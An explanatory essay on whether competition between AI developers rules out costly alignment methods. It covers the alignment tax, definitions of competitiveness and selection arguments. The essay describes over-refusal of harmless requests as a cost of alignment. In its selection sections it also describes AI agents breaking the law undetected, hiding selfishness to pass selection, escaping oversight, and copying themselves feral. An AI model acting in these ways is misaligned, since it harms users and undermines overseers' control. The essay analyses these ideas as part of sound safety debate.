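# The argument that competition rules out costly AI alignment methods

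## What it means for an alignment method to be competitive

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to reliably do what its developers or users intend, and an alignment method is a technique for solving all or part of that problem. The most familiar method is training on human feedback. A company trains a language model to predict text, pays people to compare the model's answers, and then trains the model further towards the answers they preferred. Methods like this cost money and take months, and they sometimes make the finished system worse at certain tasks.

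These costs have led to an argument about which alignment methods are worth having. AI developers compete for customers and investment, and states compete for military advantage. If a method for making AI safe is costly, the argument goes, some developers will skip it, get ahead, and eventually build the systems that matter. On this view, a costly method does not solve the alignment problem, however well it works. A method escapes the argument only if it is *competitive*, which means roughly that its users do not fall behind developers who skip it. Alignment researchers have defined the term more exactly in at least three ways, and a method can meet one definition but not another.

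### The alignment tax

The *alignment tax* is the usual name for the extra money or time an alignment method requires, or the performance it loses, compared with building the same system without it. *pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and its popularity to Paul Christiano, a researcher who once ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI. Much of the tax need not be money. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on LessWrong, a web forum where much of this discussion takes place, counts extra developer time, extra computing and lost performance. With no tax, the aligned system does everything the unaligned one would, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning the system destroys all its usefulness, and the choice is between an unaligned system and none. According to the entry, real cases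 probably fall somewhere between.

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, distinguished three kinds of alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which had appeared by January 2023.

A *performance tax* is a loss of ability caused by alignment. For example, a chatbot trained to avoid talk of killing might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen program on a laptop. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares refusals by aligned and unaligned versions of the same models. On one set of English test prompts, the aligned version of Google's Gemma 3 refused 15% and the unaligned version 1%, whereas for Meta's Llama 3.3 the rates were 7% and 8%. Only refusals of harmless requests count toward the tax, so the gap for Gemma does not by itself measure the loss, but the comparison suggests that the loss can differ a good deal between models.

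A *development tax* is the money and effort that alignment takes, such as the wages of the people who read and rank answers. Leike roughly guessed that for InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 on human feedback, this tax was 5 to 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. A *time-to-deployment tax* is the delay while a trained model that customers would already pay for goes through rounds of rating, retraining and testing. This took OpenAI about nine months the first time, but Leike wrote that with the code and data already in hand, the company could get a pretty good model within three. These figures date from the start of the chatbot era and are no guide to present ones.

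Leike also proposed a way to express lost performance as a percentage. Suppose the aligned model does worse at some task, but a developer can make up the difference by using more computing on each answer. The extra computing is then the tax. If the model always has to produce two answers and keep the better one, computing doubles and the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on one task in ten, Leike puts the tax at 40%, although counting only the extra answers, as in the first case, gives 30%. The measure is useful because it turns a vague loss of quality into an amount that can be compared with the other two taxes.

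A method can have a high tax without making a system uncompetitive. The tax is the gap between a system and the same system without the method, while competitiveness depends on how the system compares with what rivals offer. A monopolist could use a method with a 50% tax and fall behind nobody, though it would still have reasons to dislike the method, since customers pay less for a worse product and every month of delay loses sales.

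### Why safety alone was too weak a test

Christiano has remarked that avoiding an unsafe AI is easy, because one can always build a spreadsheet instead. The spreadsheet would rank first if safety were the only criterion, but the difficulty lies in how much one has to give up.

Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, built this point into a scheme for judging proposals. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) assesses each proposal on four criteria. *Outer alignment* is whether the objective that developers train for is a good one, so that they would like a system that really pursued it. *Inner alignment* is whether training will produce a system that pursues that objective, rather than some other aim that happened to score well during training. The other two criteria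 concern competitiveness. Hubinger added them because a proposal to do nothing looks excellent on the first two. Doing nothing cannot directly cause a catastrophe, but it also doesn't change what would have happened anyway, and other people are going to build advanced AI.

A safe system is supposed to reduce the risk from everyone's AI systems. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment*, Hubinger described three ways it could do this. It could help its makers align more powerful successors, or show other developers how to build AI safely. It could also give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to prevail over all rivals, which the owner could then use to make sure that only safe AI follows. All three require a capable system, but not all require one that beats its rivals in a market. For example, a system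 that helps with alignment research has to be good at research, but it doesn't have to outsell other systems.

Researchers have disagreed about how important competitiveness is. According to the summary of AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an August 2019 interview, Christiano cared more than MIRI about building aligned systems that could compete with unaligned ones, while MIRI was more willing to settle for an AI with very narrow capabilities. Christiano held this view largely because he believed that nobody could use an uncompetitive method without worldwide coordination.

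### Three definitions

Christiano's ideal is a safe AI as efficient and capable as the best AI that anyone could build by any means. Its developers would need no extra engineering for each new field of use and not much more data or computing, and they could use whatever techniques they liked. The exact version of the definition concerns the trend in the overhead. Write R for all the resources that go into an AI system and A(R) for the part that goes to alignment, counting both research and the extra cost of running the system. The method succeeds if

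A(R) / R → 0 as the systems become more powerful,

or in words, if spending on alignment grows more slowly than spending as a whole, so that its share shrinks towards nothing. A fixed bill of 100 million dollars qualifies. It is 10% of a one-billion-dollar project, 1% of a ten-billion-dollar project and 0.1% of a project ten times larger again. A surcharge of 1% that never shrinks does not qualify, though few customers would notice it. The definition is lenient in the other direction: a method that eats half the budget today passes if its share is on the way to zero, which is not much comfort to a firm that has to sell something this year.

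Hubinger's definition has two parts. A method has *training competitiveness* if a team, or group of teams, with a reasonable lead could use it to produce the safe system without losing the whole lead. It has *performance competitiveness* if the finished system would do the jobs for which people want advanced AI. One of the eleven proposals, AI safety via debate, shows that a method can look stronger on one part than on the other. In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question and train to convince a judge. Hubinger was fairly hopeful about the training, because models that improve by playing against each other had already done very well at board games, though getting enough data could be a problem. Hubinger was less hopeful about performance, because a debating system answers questions, and wondered whether that would be enough in a very competitive marketplace.

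Hubinger revised the criteria in a later post. According to *notes on how do we become confident in the safety*, a reader's summary of that post, the question about the product became whether the models developers are aiming for would be competent enough that others do not surpass them and make them obsolete. This is a harder test than the one from 2020, because a system can be useful for its intended jobs and still be replaced by something better. The competition argument is about this kind of replacement.

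Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, divided the idea differently. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had searched an alignment forum for the word "competitive" and found that people usually meant performance, sometimes cost, and sometimes both at once. So the post separates three properties, each a matter of degree:

- A system is *performance-competitive* to the extent that it does the relevant tasks as well as competing systems, or better.
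- It is *cost-competitive* to the extent that it costs less than they do to build or to run.
- It is *date-competitive* to the extent that its makers can create it sooner than the competing systems, or at least not much later.

Competitions can be classified the same way. Good performance helps you win a performance competition, and low cost helps you win a cost competition. A date competition depends mainly on who builds the system first. Most real competitions are all three to some degree. Kokotajlo also rated a few alignment proposals, calling the ratings "hot takes". He rated training the best existing systems to have human values as very performance-competitive and fairly cost-competitive, but poor on date because it looked hard to get right and therefore slow. He rated training systems to imitate humans and then scaling them up step by step as decent on date and weaker on performance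 and cost.

Hubinger's training competitiveness covers much of what Kokotajlo splits into cost and date competitiveness. However, the cost of running a finished system doesn't clearly fit either of Hubinger's two definitions. Kokotajlo counts it under cost, and Christiano counts it as overhead.

### One method under all three

Suppose a frontier developer, an organisation able to train models about as capable as the best in existence, uses an invented method called gatekeeping. The developer trains its model exactly as its rivals train theirs. Before release, specialists spend four months trying to provoke dangerous behaviour and fixing what they find, for a fixed fee of $100 million. After release, a second, smaller model checks every answer before it is sent. This monitor adds 10% to computing costs and has to grow in proportion to the model it checks. The finished system does every job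 as well as the rivals' systems do.

Gatekeeping fails Christiano's definition of competitiveness because the monitor takes 10% at every scale, and that share would have to shrink towards zero. The fixed fee isn't a problem, because its share falls as projects get bigger. The method would pass if the monitor could stay the same size while the main model grew.

By Hubinger's definition, the method is competitive if the developer is far enough ahead. A developer with a year's lead still has eight months left after the four months of testing, and its product fills every role that a rival's could. With a three-month lead, the same method fails on training competitiveness. The monitor's 10% hardly matters here, unless the higher price drives customers away.

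Kokotajlo's scheme rates a method separately on performance, cost and date, and doesn't combine the ratings into an overall score. Gatekeeping performs as well as its rivals, but it costs 10% more and arrives four months later. Whether that is good enough depends on the contest. Over decades of ordinary commerce, the delay would come to matter little, but the extra cost would remain a disadvantage. In a date competition, the delay matters more than the cost. The date competition people worry about most is a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating much of AI research to far exceeding human experts. A developer that enters a takeoff four months late may never catch up, however little it spends on computing.

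So it makes little sense to call a method uncompetitive without naming the contest and the rival. The comparison so far has been with another frontier developer, which has to train its own model. But some rivals can start from an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can run or modify it. Someone who downloads such a model pays almost nothing for its training and can skip the four months of testing and the monitor. Gatekeeping looks expensive compared with that rival, and how it compares on performance depends on how far the downloaded model lags behind the frontier.

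## The argument, premise by premise

Writers on AI usually put the competition argument in a sentence or two, so it is easy to miss how many separate claims it contains. For a particular alignment method, such as gatekeeping, it has six steps:

1. The method has a cost in performance, money or time.
2. Several developers can build comparable systems without it.
3. Nothing enforceable stops them.
4. Developers who avoid the cost gain influence over those who pay it.
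5. So systems without the method eventually come to predominate.
6. So the method does not solve the alignment problem.

"Influence" here means customers, investment, computing power, military strength, or anything else that lets a developer shape what later AI systems are like.

Steps 1 to 4 are empirical. In principle, someone could measure how much of a burden gatekeeping is, count the developers able to do without it, read the laws that bind them, and check whether the ones that skip it grow faster. The claim about restraint is the hardest to check, because it covers the future as well as the present. Steps 5 and 6 are inferences. Step 6 also depends on what counts as a solution. The definition in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* does not require safe developers to keep up with extremely incautious ones.

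Step 4 doesn't follow from step 1 alone, because a cost makes a developer lose influence only if nothing outweighs it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a catastrophe, accepts that competition can push developers towards earlier release and less testing, but adds that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. Anyone who claims that competition has this effect therefore has to show it for the particular setting.

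There is also a gap between steps 4 and 5. The premises establish that developers could skip the method and would gain by it, but the conclusion requires that at least one does. This gap shrinks as the number of developers grows. If each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of skipping the method, the chance that at least one does is 41%. With twenty developers, it is 88%. Real developers watch each other, so their choices aren't independent. They might skip the method because a competitor did, or all adopt it after one of them has an accident.

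### Taking away one premise at a time

Suppose a developer called Alder uses gatekeeping and its rival Birch skips it. Birch releases its model four months earlier and sells it a little more cheaply. It wins customers, spends the income on a larger model, and does the same again in the next round. After enough rounds, most of the AI in use comes from Birch. All four premises hold in this story, and the argument goes through as far as step 5. Now change one thing at a time:

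- **The cost disappears.** Alder's engineers learn to run the tests during training, and they shrink the monitor until it costs next to nothing. Birch saves nothing by leaving them out.
- **The rival can't keep up.** Birch cannot train a model nearly as good as Alder's. Its model is cheap and early, but few people want it.
- **A law applies to both.** The law requires a monitor, and inspectors can check that one is running. Birch would still gain by skipping it, but cannot.
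- **Customers care.** Hospitals and banks make up most of the market, and they refuse to buy a model that nobody has tested. Birch is earlier and cheaper, and loses anyway.

In each case the other three premises still hold, but Birch does not take over by skipping gatekeeping. It might still take over for some other reason, such as having better engineers.

The case in which customers care needs the most defence, because in it a competitor can spend resources on alignment without falling behind its rivals. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, describe a mathematical model in which this can happen. The competitors are lineages of AI systems, and the systems within each lineage share trained parameters and infrastructure. Aligned systems spend some of their resources on serving humans, while self-directed ones spend everything on copying themselves, so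 the aligned systems normally grow more slowly. But systems that share technology can fail together, and afterwards humans may choose to restore the ones that have helped them.

In an invented example, a self-directed lineage doubles in a normal year and an aligned one grows by 80%. One year in ten, a shared failure cuts the self-directed lineage to a tenth of its size but only halves the aligned one, because people repair it first. After ten years, the self-directed lineage is about 51 times its original size (2⁹ × 0.1). The aligned one is about 99 times its original size (1.8⁹ × 0.5), even though it grew more slowly in nine of the ten years.

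The result is fragile, though. If people repair both lineages equally well, so that both merely halve, the self-directed one grows 256-fold and easily outgrows the other. The same happens if it learns to repair itself. Lo and Zhao find both weaknesses in their own model, where a lineage can also mix the two kinds of behaviour. Selection favours no alignment if humans are too inaccurate in choosing whom to restore, or if AI systems can restore themselves well enough. Choosing carefully also takes effort, while everyone enjoys the benefits, so humans may stop bothering. Even where some alignment survives, it may be too little for humans to survive alongside the AI systems. The model refutes the claim that selection always removes costly alignment, but it doesn't show that the favourable conditions will last.

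Competition might also help people when no developer has an aligned system. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) studies a market in which every provider's AI has aims that differ from the user's. It shows how the user can get the benefits of alignment if some weighted average of the providers' aims comes close to the user's own. For example, a patient might want a treatment that is both effective and cheap, while one provider's AI aims only for effectiveness and another's only for a low price. A mixture of those two aims matches the patient's, although neither does alone.

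This condition is plausible if every developer tries to serve its users and each one errs in a different direction. It fails if they all err in the same direction, for instance because every provider wants to keep its users online for longer. The result also assumes a well-specified task and a user who is free to draw on several systems. It is therefore much more relevant to whether a chatbot gives honest medical advice than to whether an AI system could seize control from its users.

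### What "eventually" has to mean

Even if every premise is true today, the argument can fail because of the word "eventually" in step 5. The cost of a method can fall, governments can pass laws, and buyers can become more careful. If developers who skip the method would need fifteen years to predominate, and an enforceable treaty arrives after ten, they never predominate. "Eventually" therefore has to mean "before any of the four premises stops being true".

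It also has to mean "before the costly method has done its job". Alder might use its well-tested systems for alignment research and discover a replacement for gatekeeping that costs nothing. If Birch overtakes Alder only after that, gatekeeping has already helped to solve the problem, and Birch has no reason to avoid the replacement.

Saying "eventually" without giving a time frame also leaves unclear how large the cost has to be. Even a tiny difference in growth would decide the outcome given unlimited time and premises that never change, but over five years it would hardly matter, and luck or good management could easily outweigh it.

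### From human evolution to AI engineering

The argument began as one about the very long run. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a future population of minds, some of which devote part of their resources to things that humans value, such as art, humour and friendship. Others devote everything to growth. If the valued activities no longer help anyone survive or multiply, the minds that drop them will crowd out the rest, even though nobody wanted this. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the winners are complex and intelligent but not conscious. He argued that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be globally coordinated control over evolution, so that the traits people care about would stop being a handicap.

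Bostrom's argument already has the main parts of the later one: a burden, competitors who avoid it, no authority to restrain them, and a population that changes as a result. In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala (2012) applied similar reasoning to people who use technology to remove human limitations. Sotala compared this to Spiegelman's monster, a strand of viral RNA that shed most of its genes in a laboratory where it no longer needed them, and then copied itself faster than the original. Some people might refuse to strip away their humanity in this way, but, Sotala wrote, "If you don't do it, then someone else will." Sotala claimed only that, with enough time, these others may end up ruling the world.

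Paul Christiano turned this line of thought into a standard for engineers. Bostrom's minds could not make friendship cost less, whereas researchers might be able to make an alignment method cost less. The argument then becomes a reason to look for cheaper methods, as well as a reason to worry about the future. (Dan Hendrycks later returned to the evolutionary version and applied it to AI developers.)

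### Christiano's two reasons

In an essay on the goals of alignment research, Christiano asked for methods that are secure, competitive and scalable. A secure method keeps working under adversarial conditions, and a scalable one keeps working as the underlying learning becomes more powerful. He gave two reasons for insisting on competitiveness, one of which concerns rivals.

One reason to require competitiveness, Christiano thought, is that a stricter standard would make it harder for researchers to be too optimistic. It is easy to tell when a method is plausibly competitive, but very hard to tell how far an uncompetitive method falls short. For example, a method that forbids developers to use some technique clearly isn't competitive in general, since that technique might turn out to be the best way to build AI. But nobody can say in advance how much developers would lose by giving it up,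 so researchers can easily persuade themselves that things will probably be fine.

This is a persuasive reason for choosing research projects, but it does not predict what developers will do. A method may fail the standard and later turn out to add so little overhead that everybody uses it. Christiano argues that researchers cannot count on this beforehand.

The other reason is that nobody can use an uncompetitive method unilaterally. If reliable control makes a system less efficient, by default the most efficient systems will come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe, or perhaps from people who would welcome unaligned AI. Governments might prevent this by requiring adequate spending on alignment or by restricting the kinds of AI that companies may deploy. Christiano expected such rules to be hard to enforce within one country and harder between countries, because a country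 that held back its AI industry would risk losing its lead to a less careful one.

Christiano expected society to be able and willing to pay some efficiency cost for alignment, so he did not conclude that only a free method would be useful. He thought that a higher cost would make the coordination problem harder, and that researchers should therefore make that problem as easy as they can. The size of the cost matters a great deal in his version, since people might agree on a 5% tax but not on a 50% one. The six-step version loses this distinction because its first premise is true of any cost, however small.

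Later technical work usually treats the alignment tax as a matter of degree too. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists seven conditions that can make alignment techniques fail. One is that developers are unwilling or unable to bear the safety tax, another name for the alignment tax. A higher tax gives developers a stronger incentive to proceed without bearing it. The paper's extreme example is a proposal to build only AI at the level of 2010, which, like Christiano's spreadsheet, gives up too much for many developers to accept.

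*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) applies the same standard to its own method, which adds synthetic text to the material a language model first learns from. It argues that developers are more likely to adopt safety techniques that are simple to implement and do little damage to a model's general abilities. The method looks good by that measure because it fits into existing training, needs no new algorithm, and appears to reduce general abilities only slightly. These judgements come from the people who developed the method, but they show how the competition argument can influence what researchers choose to build.

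### Three strengths of the claim

People draw conclusions of very different strength from the argument, and evidence for a weak one is often no help to a strong one.

**Costly methods need coordination.** Christiano, who makes this claim, allows that developers might coordinate and describes only what happens by default if they don't. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, he described one way they might fail to coordinate. If people see a general danger from AI but nobody can point to a specific fix, they can only ask developers to stop doing something useful. He expected many developers to answer that somebody else would then do it, and do it worse. He thought it might be possible to persuade them to stop, but did not know for how long.

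Christiano has guessed that without any competitive pressure the problem might still be about a third as large, because people want to be richer next year whether or not they have rivals. So an agreement between rivals would not remove every reason to skip a costly method.

**Costly methods will be abandoned.** *Driven to Extinction: The Terminal Logic of Superintelligence* makes this claim without qualification. It argues that developing AI without safeguards is more profitable, so the most reckless companies "will inevitably outperform" the responsible ones. It also argues that nobody will agree to stop, and that governments would evade a ban by working in secret. The claim holds only if the premises about restraint and influence are true everywhere and stay true. "Inevitably" would be wrong if buyers in a few industries punished unsafe products, or if states could enforce even one treaty.

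*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) comes close to the same view about the race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as capable as people across most intellectual work. It argues that developers in both countries are rationally minimising the alignment tax because they fear that the other country will build it first. Its example is that major AI companies have closed safety teams. That is some evidence of falling effort, but a company can close a team and keep using the methods the team developed. A company could also minimise the tax without giving up alignment, by switching to a method that has a lower tax and works just as well.

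**Alignment is impossible under competition.** The pseudonymous A. Nobody argues in *Capitalism as the Catalyst for AGI-Induced Human Extinction* that humans cannot keep control of artificial general intelligence indefinitely, and has defended the view that competitive pressure makes alignment structurally impossible, not just difficult. This claim is much stronger than the six steps, which are about one method with one cost. Ruling out alignment altogether would require showing that every possible method will always have a cost large enough to matter. Christiano, who was looking for a method without such a cost, wrote that he did not yet see any fundamental obstruction to finding one.

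A. Nobody also argues that even a system that starts out aligned will eventually change its own objectives and escape human oversight. If that is true, competition is not what makes alignment impossible, because a single developer with no rivals and unlimited time would face the same problem.

Critics have objected that the argument shows only that extinction could happen. A. Nobody replies that, given enough time, "could" becomes "will". This holds if the yearly chance of disaster stays above some fixed level. With a 10% chance every year, the chance that disaster has happened passes 99% after 44 years. But if the yearly chance starts at 10% and halves each year, the total never rises above about 19%. The reply therefore has to show that the danger will not keep shrinking as alignment methods get cheaper or rules get stricter.

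## How selection could favour developers who skip safety

Systems without the method can come to predominate (step 5 of the argument) without anybody wanting it. The mechanism is selection, in which the make-up of a population changes because some variants grow, survive or spread more than others. Here the population is AI developers, and the variants are their safety practices.

Selection requires three conditions. First, developers' practices have to differ, as they do when Alder uses gatekeeping and Birch skips it. Second, the practices have to last. If both developers tossed a coin before each release to decide whether to test it, Birch's growth this year would not affect how much AI goes untested next year. Third, one practice has to help its users grow faster or attract more imitators.

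That last condition is easy to get wrong. If Birch grows because it has better engineers, its untested AI spreads too, even though skipping the tests didn't help it grow. Biologists call this hitchhiking, after useless or harmful genes that spread because they sit next to a useful one. In that case, Alder could solve its problem by hiring better engineers and keep its tests. So a list of careless developers that grew quickly would not show that carelessness caused their growth.

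### The odds formula

Let x be the share of the AI business that belongs to developers who skip the method. The share could be of revenue, computing power, or anything else that counts as influence. Let d be the yearly growth rate of those developers minus the growth rate of the careful ones. The *replicator equation*, the standard equation for types that multiply at different speeds, then takes this form:

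rate of change of x = d × x × (1 − x)

The product x × (1 − x) is largest when each group has half the business and small when either has very little. A given advantage therefore shifts the most business midway through a takeover and little near the start or end.

The result is simpler in terms of odds. Write R for x / (1 − x), which is the skippers' business divided by the careful developers' business. Each group grows exponentially at its own rate, and dividing one by the other leaves only the difference between the rates:

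R(t) = R(0) exp(dt)

R(0) is the odds today, t is the number of years from now, and exp(dt) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power d × t. If Alder doubles its revenue in a year and Birch triples its own, the odds in Birch's favour rise by a factor of 3/2, which corresponds to a d of about 0.41. Alder loses ground to Birch even though its revenue doubled, because growth that both developers share cancels out.

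Each time the odds double, a 10% share rises to 18%, a 50% share to 67%, and a 90% share to 95%. The careful developers never disappear entirely, and how many years they take to become marginal depends on d and the starting odds.

If R(0) is zero, R stays zero. So even with the formula, step 5 doesn't follow from step 4, because somebody still has to skip the method first.

The formula also assumes that d stays the same. Suppose instead that buyers don't ask about testing while untested models are rare, but demand proof of it as accidents accumulate. The first developer to skip the tests gains 0.1 in yearly growth, but this advantage shrinks as others follow, so d = 0.1 − 0.2x. When half the business is untested, d reaches zero and the shares stop changing, so developers who skip the tests never take over the market. This would refute step 5, though untested AI with half the market might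 still cause a catastrophe.

### What gets selected

Influence can pass from Alder to Birch in several ways. Some change which firms exist, while others change how existing firms behave.

Bankruptcy is a crude filter for safety methods because a firm fails with all its practices at once, and a buyer may pick up its models and staff. It also removes only firms that can't cover their costs, so one developer can earn less than another for decades and still survive. And because there are few frontier developers, chance has a large effect. If one out of five fails, the reason may be a bad contract or a lawsuit, so the average caution of the other four is partly a matter of luck.

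Firms grow when they reinvest profit. Say Alder and Birch each own servers worth $1 billion, which bring in $200 million a year after ordinary costs, and gatekeeping costs Alder $50 million of that. If both spend all their profit on more servers, Birch grows by 20% and Alder by 15%. The $50 million is only 5% of Alder's capital, but losing it cuts Alder's growth by a quarter, and the odds in Birch's favour rise by about 4% a year. The alignment tax is therefore a different number from d, and the relationship between them depends partly on profit margins. Many AI developers expand on investors' money before they earn a profit, so their d depends a good deal on what investors believe.

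When rivals imitate each other, selection acts on methods rather than firms. Alder's managers notice Birch's success and drop gatekeeping while Alder is still thriving. This can happen in a week, whereas bankruptcy and reinvestment take years. But imitation can also protect a costly method. If Alder works out that Birch owes its success to a better training technique, it can copy the technique and keep the tests. Safety methods that improve the product can spread by imitation too.

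Models can also spread by copying, largely regardless of how well the firm that made them does. People download an open-weight model, modify it and share the versions they like. A version with its refusals removed may spread widely even if it earns its maker nothing. Gatekeeping would only partly survive this copying. The copies would keep the fixes made during testing, which are part of the model's parameters, but would not include the separate monitor.

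States can lose wars, territory or independence to rivals with better AI. Selection here acts on the whole state, including its army, economy and laws, and its rules on AI safety are a small part of that. Such defeats are rare, and a state that is falling behind may copy its rival's weapons before it is defeated. Selecting for a particular safety method in this way would take a very long series of wars, although a single war could decide who controls AI.

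### How strongly ordinary markets select

The economist Armen Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that markets can reward good practices even if nobody knows which practices are good. He imagined travellers who leave Chicago on roads chosen at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and none of them had to plan it. Likewise, Birch can profit from skipping tests without having calculated that it would. But Alchian's firms need only make some profit to survive, not the largest possible profit, so a careful developer with a comfortable margin survives too.

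In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter (1982) treated firms' routines as something like genes. Firms keep their routines while results are good enough and look for new ones when profits disappoint. As profitable firms expand, so does the use of their routines. If AI developers behave like this, they could keep a costly safety routine for years while the industry is booming, then reconsider it as soon as profits fall.

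The best evidence on the strength of market selection comes from studies of productivity. Chad Syverson's *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) reviewed comparisons of plants within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries. On average, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity in its industry made 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as one at the 10th percentile. In China and India the ratio was more than five. Making half as much from the same inputs is a far worse handicap than the 10% that gatekeeping adds to computing costs, yet industries continue to contain plants that do so.

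Selection still occurs, since less productive plants close more often, and some of the measured productivity gap reflects differences in price and quality. Plants also change places in the productivity ranking. A plant's productivity in one year predicts the next year's with a coefficient of roughly 0.6 to 0.8, so if the same relationship holds every year, half of a typical advantage is gone within about one and a half to three years. This fits poorly with a formula in which d never changes. In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) also separated plants' technical efficiency from the demand for their products, and found that demand mattered more for survival.

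Competition may be harsher in AI than in most markets. In an earlier study of ready-mixed concrete, which spoils if it travels far, Syverson (2004) found smaller productivity gaps where many producers were close enough to compete for the same customers. An AI model can reach customers all over the world at once, and some of them can switch supplier in an afternoon. But a few very large firms with patient investors can tolerate inefficiency for a long time. The manufacturing figures are strong evidence against the idea that any cost, however small, soon drives a firm out of business, but much weaker evidence that AI developers could survive a large one.

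### Hendrycks's argument

Selection might also shape the character of AI systems. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, expects it to make them selfish. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues as follows:

1. Evolution by natural selection gives rise to selfish behaviour.
2. Natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development.
3. So future AI agents will have selfish tendencies, which will erode human control.

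A system is "selfish" here if it spreads itself at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Hendrycks supports the first premise by arguing that a population of altruists is unstable, because a selfish newcomer can exploit all the others. He doubts that the reasons animals cooperate would apply between advanced AI and people. Animals help partners who can return the favour, but humans would have little to offer AI systems. Animals also help relatives who share their genes, but AI systems have very little information in common with humans. Finally, groups of animals that help each other can do better than other groups, but AI systems could form such groups without humans.

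The second premise rests on the same three conditions, applied to AI systems. AI systems vary, new systems resemble old ones because developers copy, modify and imitate them, and people adopt some systems more than others. Suppose one company instructs its AI agent never to break the law, while another only tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when it expects to go undetected. Where undetected lawbreaking is profitable, the second agent gets better results, and other companies copy it. The effect grows with competition and variation, and Hendrycks expects plenty of both.

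The argument is weakest where it moves from selection to selfishness. The three conditions guarantee that something will spread, but they don't determine what. Hendrycks lists car designs and musical genres among the things that evolve, and these don't try to seize power. AI agents, unlike cars, can act on the world, and this ability makes the argument worrying more than the three conditions do. The conclusion is also stronger than the premises, since Hendrycks claims only that natural selection *may* be a dominant force but concludes that AI agents *will* have selfish tendencies.

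### Wild animals and domestic ones

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets the three conditions. They object that Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it will occur, then draws a conclusion that fits only blind selection, where nobody chooses which individuals reproduce. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, but selection has made most dogs meeker because breeders keep aggressive ones from reproducing.

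Biologists usually define domestication by who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems have so far been thoroughly domesticated. GPT-5 exists because people decided to build it, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and made altered copies of itself.

The two philosophers point out that domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since some breeders have wanted vicious dogs and an army may want lethal AI. In *The Selfish Machine*, a more popular version of the argument, Boudry (2025) adds that even hostile states would want killer robots that obey them, not ones that turn on their makers.

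This is a good answer to Hendrycks, but it mostly doesn't affect the six-step argument. Birch doesn't want a dangerous model either, but it wants to save four months and accepts a risk that it believes is small. Breeders also compete with each other. Commercial breeders completely control the reproduction of meat chickens, and they have selected for such fast growth that many of the birds have trouble walking. They didn't intend to make the birds lame, but buyers paid for cheap meat, and a breeder who ignored them would have lost their business.

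Boudry and Friederich reply that buyers can also pay for safety. Air travel became much safer while airlines competed, partly because passengers cared about safety. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, under strict standards. Boudry and Friederich claim only that competition need not erode safety where customers, regulators or courts reward it, and they concede that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor, which has a limited number of well-understood ways to fail. Their reply therefore depends on such rewards or restraints existing, which proponents of the competition argument deny.

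### How breeders could lose control

A breeder can select against a trait only if it shows. Dogs that bite are easy to spot, but developers understand the inner workings of their models poorly. Boudry and Friederich answer that breeders worked in similar ignorance for most of history and still got roughly what they wanted, although some potato varieties unexpectedly turned poisonous. They also consider AI systems that hide their selfishness to pass selection, and find the idea close to circular, since a system with that motive must already be selfish. This seems to dismiss the idea too quickly, because if the people who rate a model prefer answers that look right, training will favour such answers even if the model has no selfish motive at the start. Boudry and Friederich are more convincing when they ask why deception should build up over many generations of models without developers noticing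 and selecting against it.

Developers could also stop choosing which agents to run. A company might let a program start more copies of whichever agent earned the most the previous week. Humans would have written the rule, but nobody would check how those agents made their money.

The clearest loss of control would be AI systems that copy themselves without human supervision. If the copies varied, they would be like farm animals gone feral, and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the danger would then be grave. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think this could happen fairly soon. *Evolvable AI* (2026), their paper, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. Evolution in such an ecosystem could be very fast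 because, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explains in its account of their work, AI systems could pass on what they had learned and improve themselves by design, without waiting for lucky mutations. The three researchers want absolute, central human control over AI reproduction.

Open-weight models already make complete central control over copying impossible. They do not yet form an ecosystem, because a person usually decides to download and modify each copy. The process is more like selective breeding by thousands of people who have different goals and no common authority over them.

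Boudry, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), thinks the feral case is further away than Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) invokes the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about a serious threat is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures. The principle gives a reason to act early, but it isn't evidence of how near the threat is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators first need a reproducible way to tell when a deployed system has become evolvable enough to justify controls on its copying.

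## Why developers may cut safety before they lose

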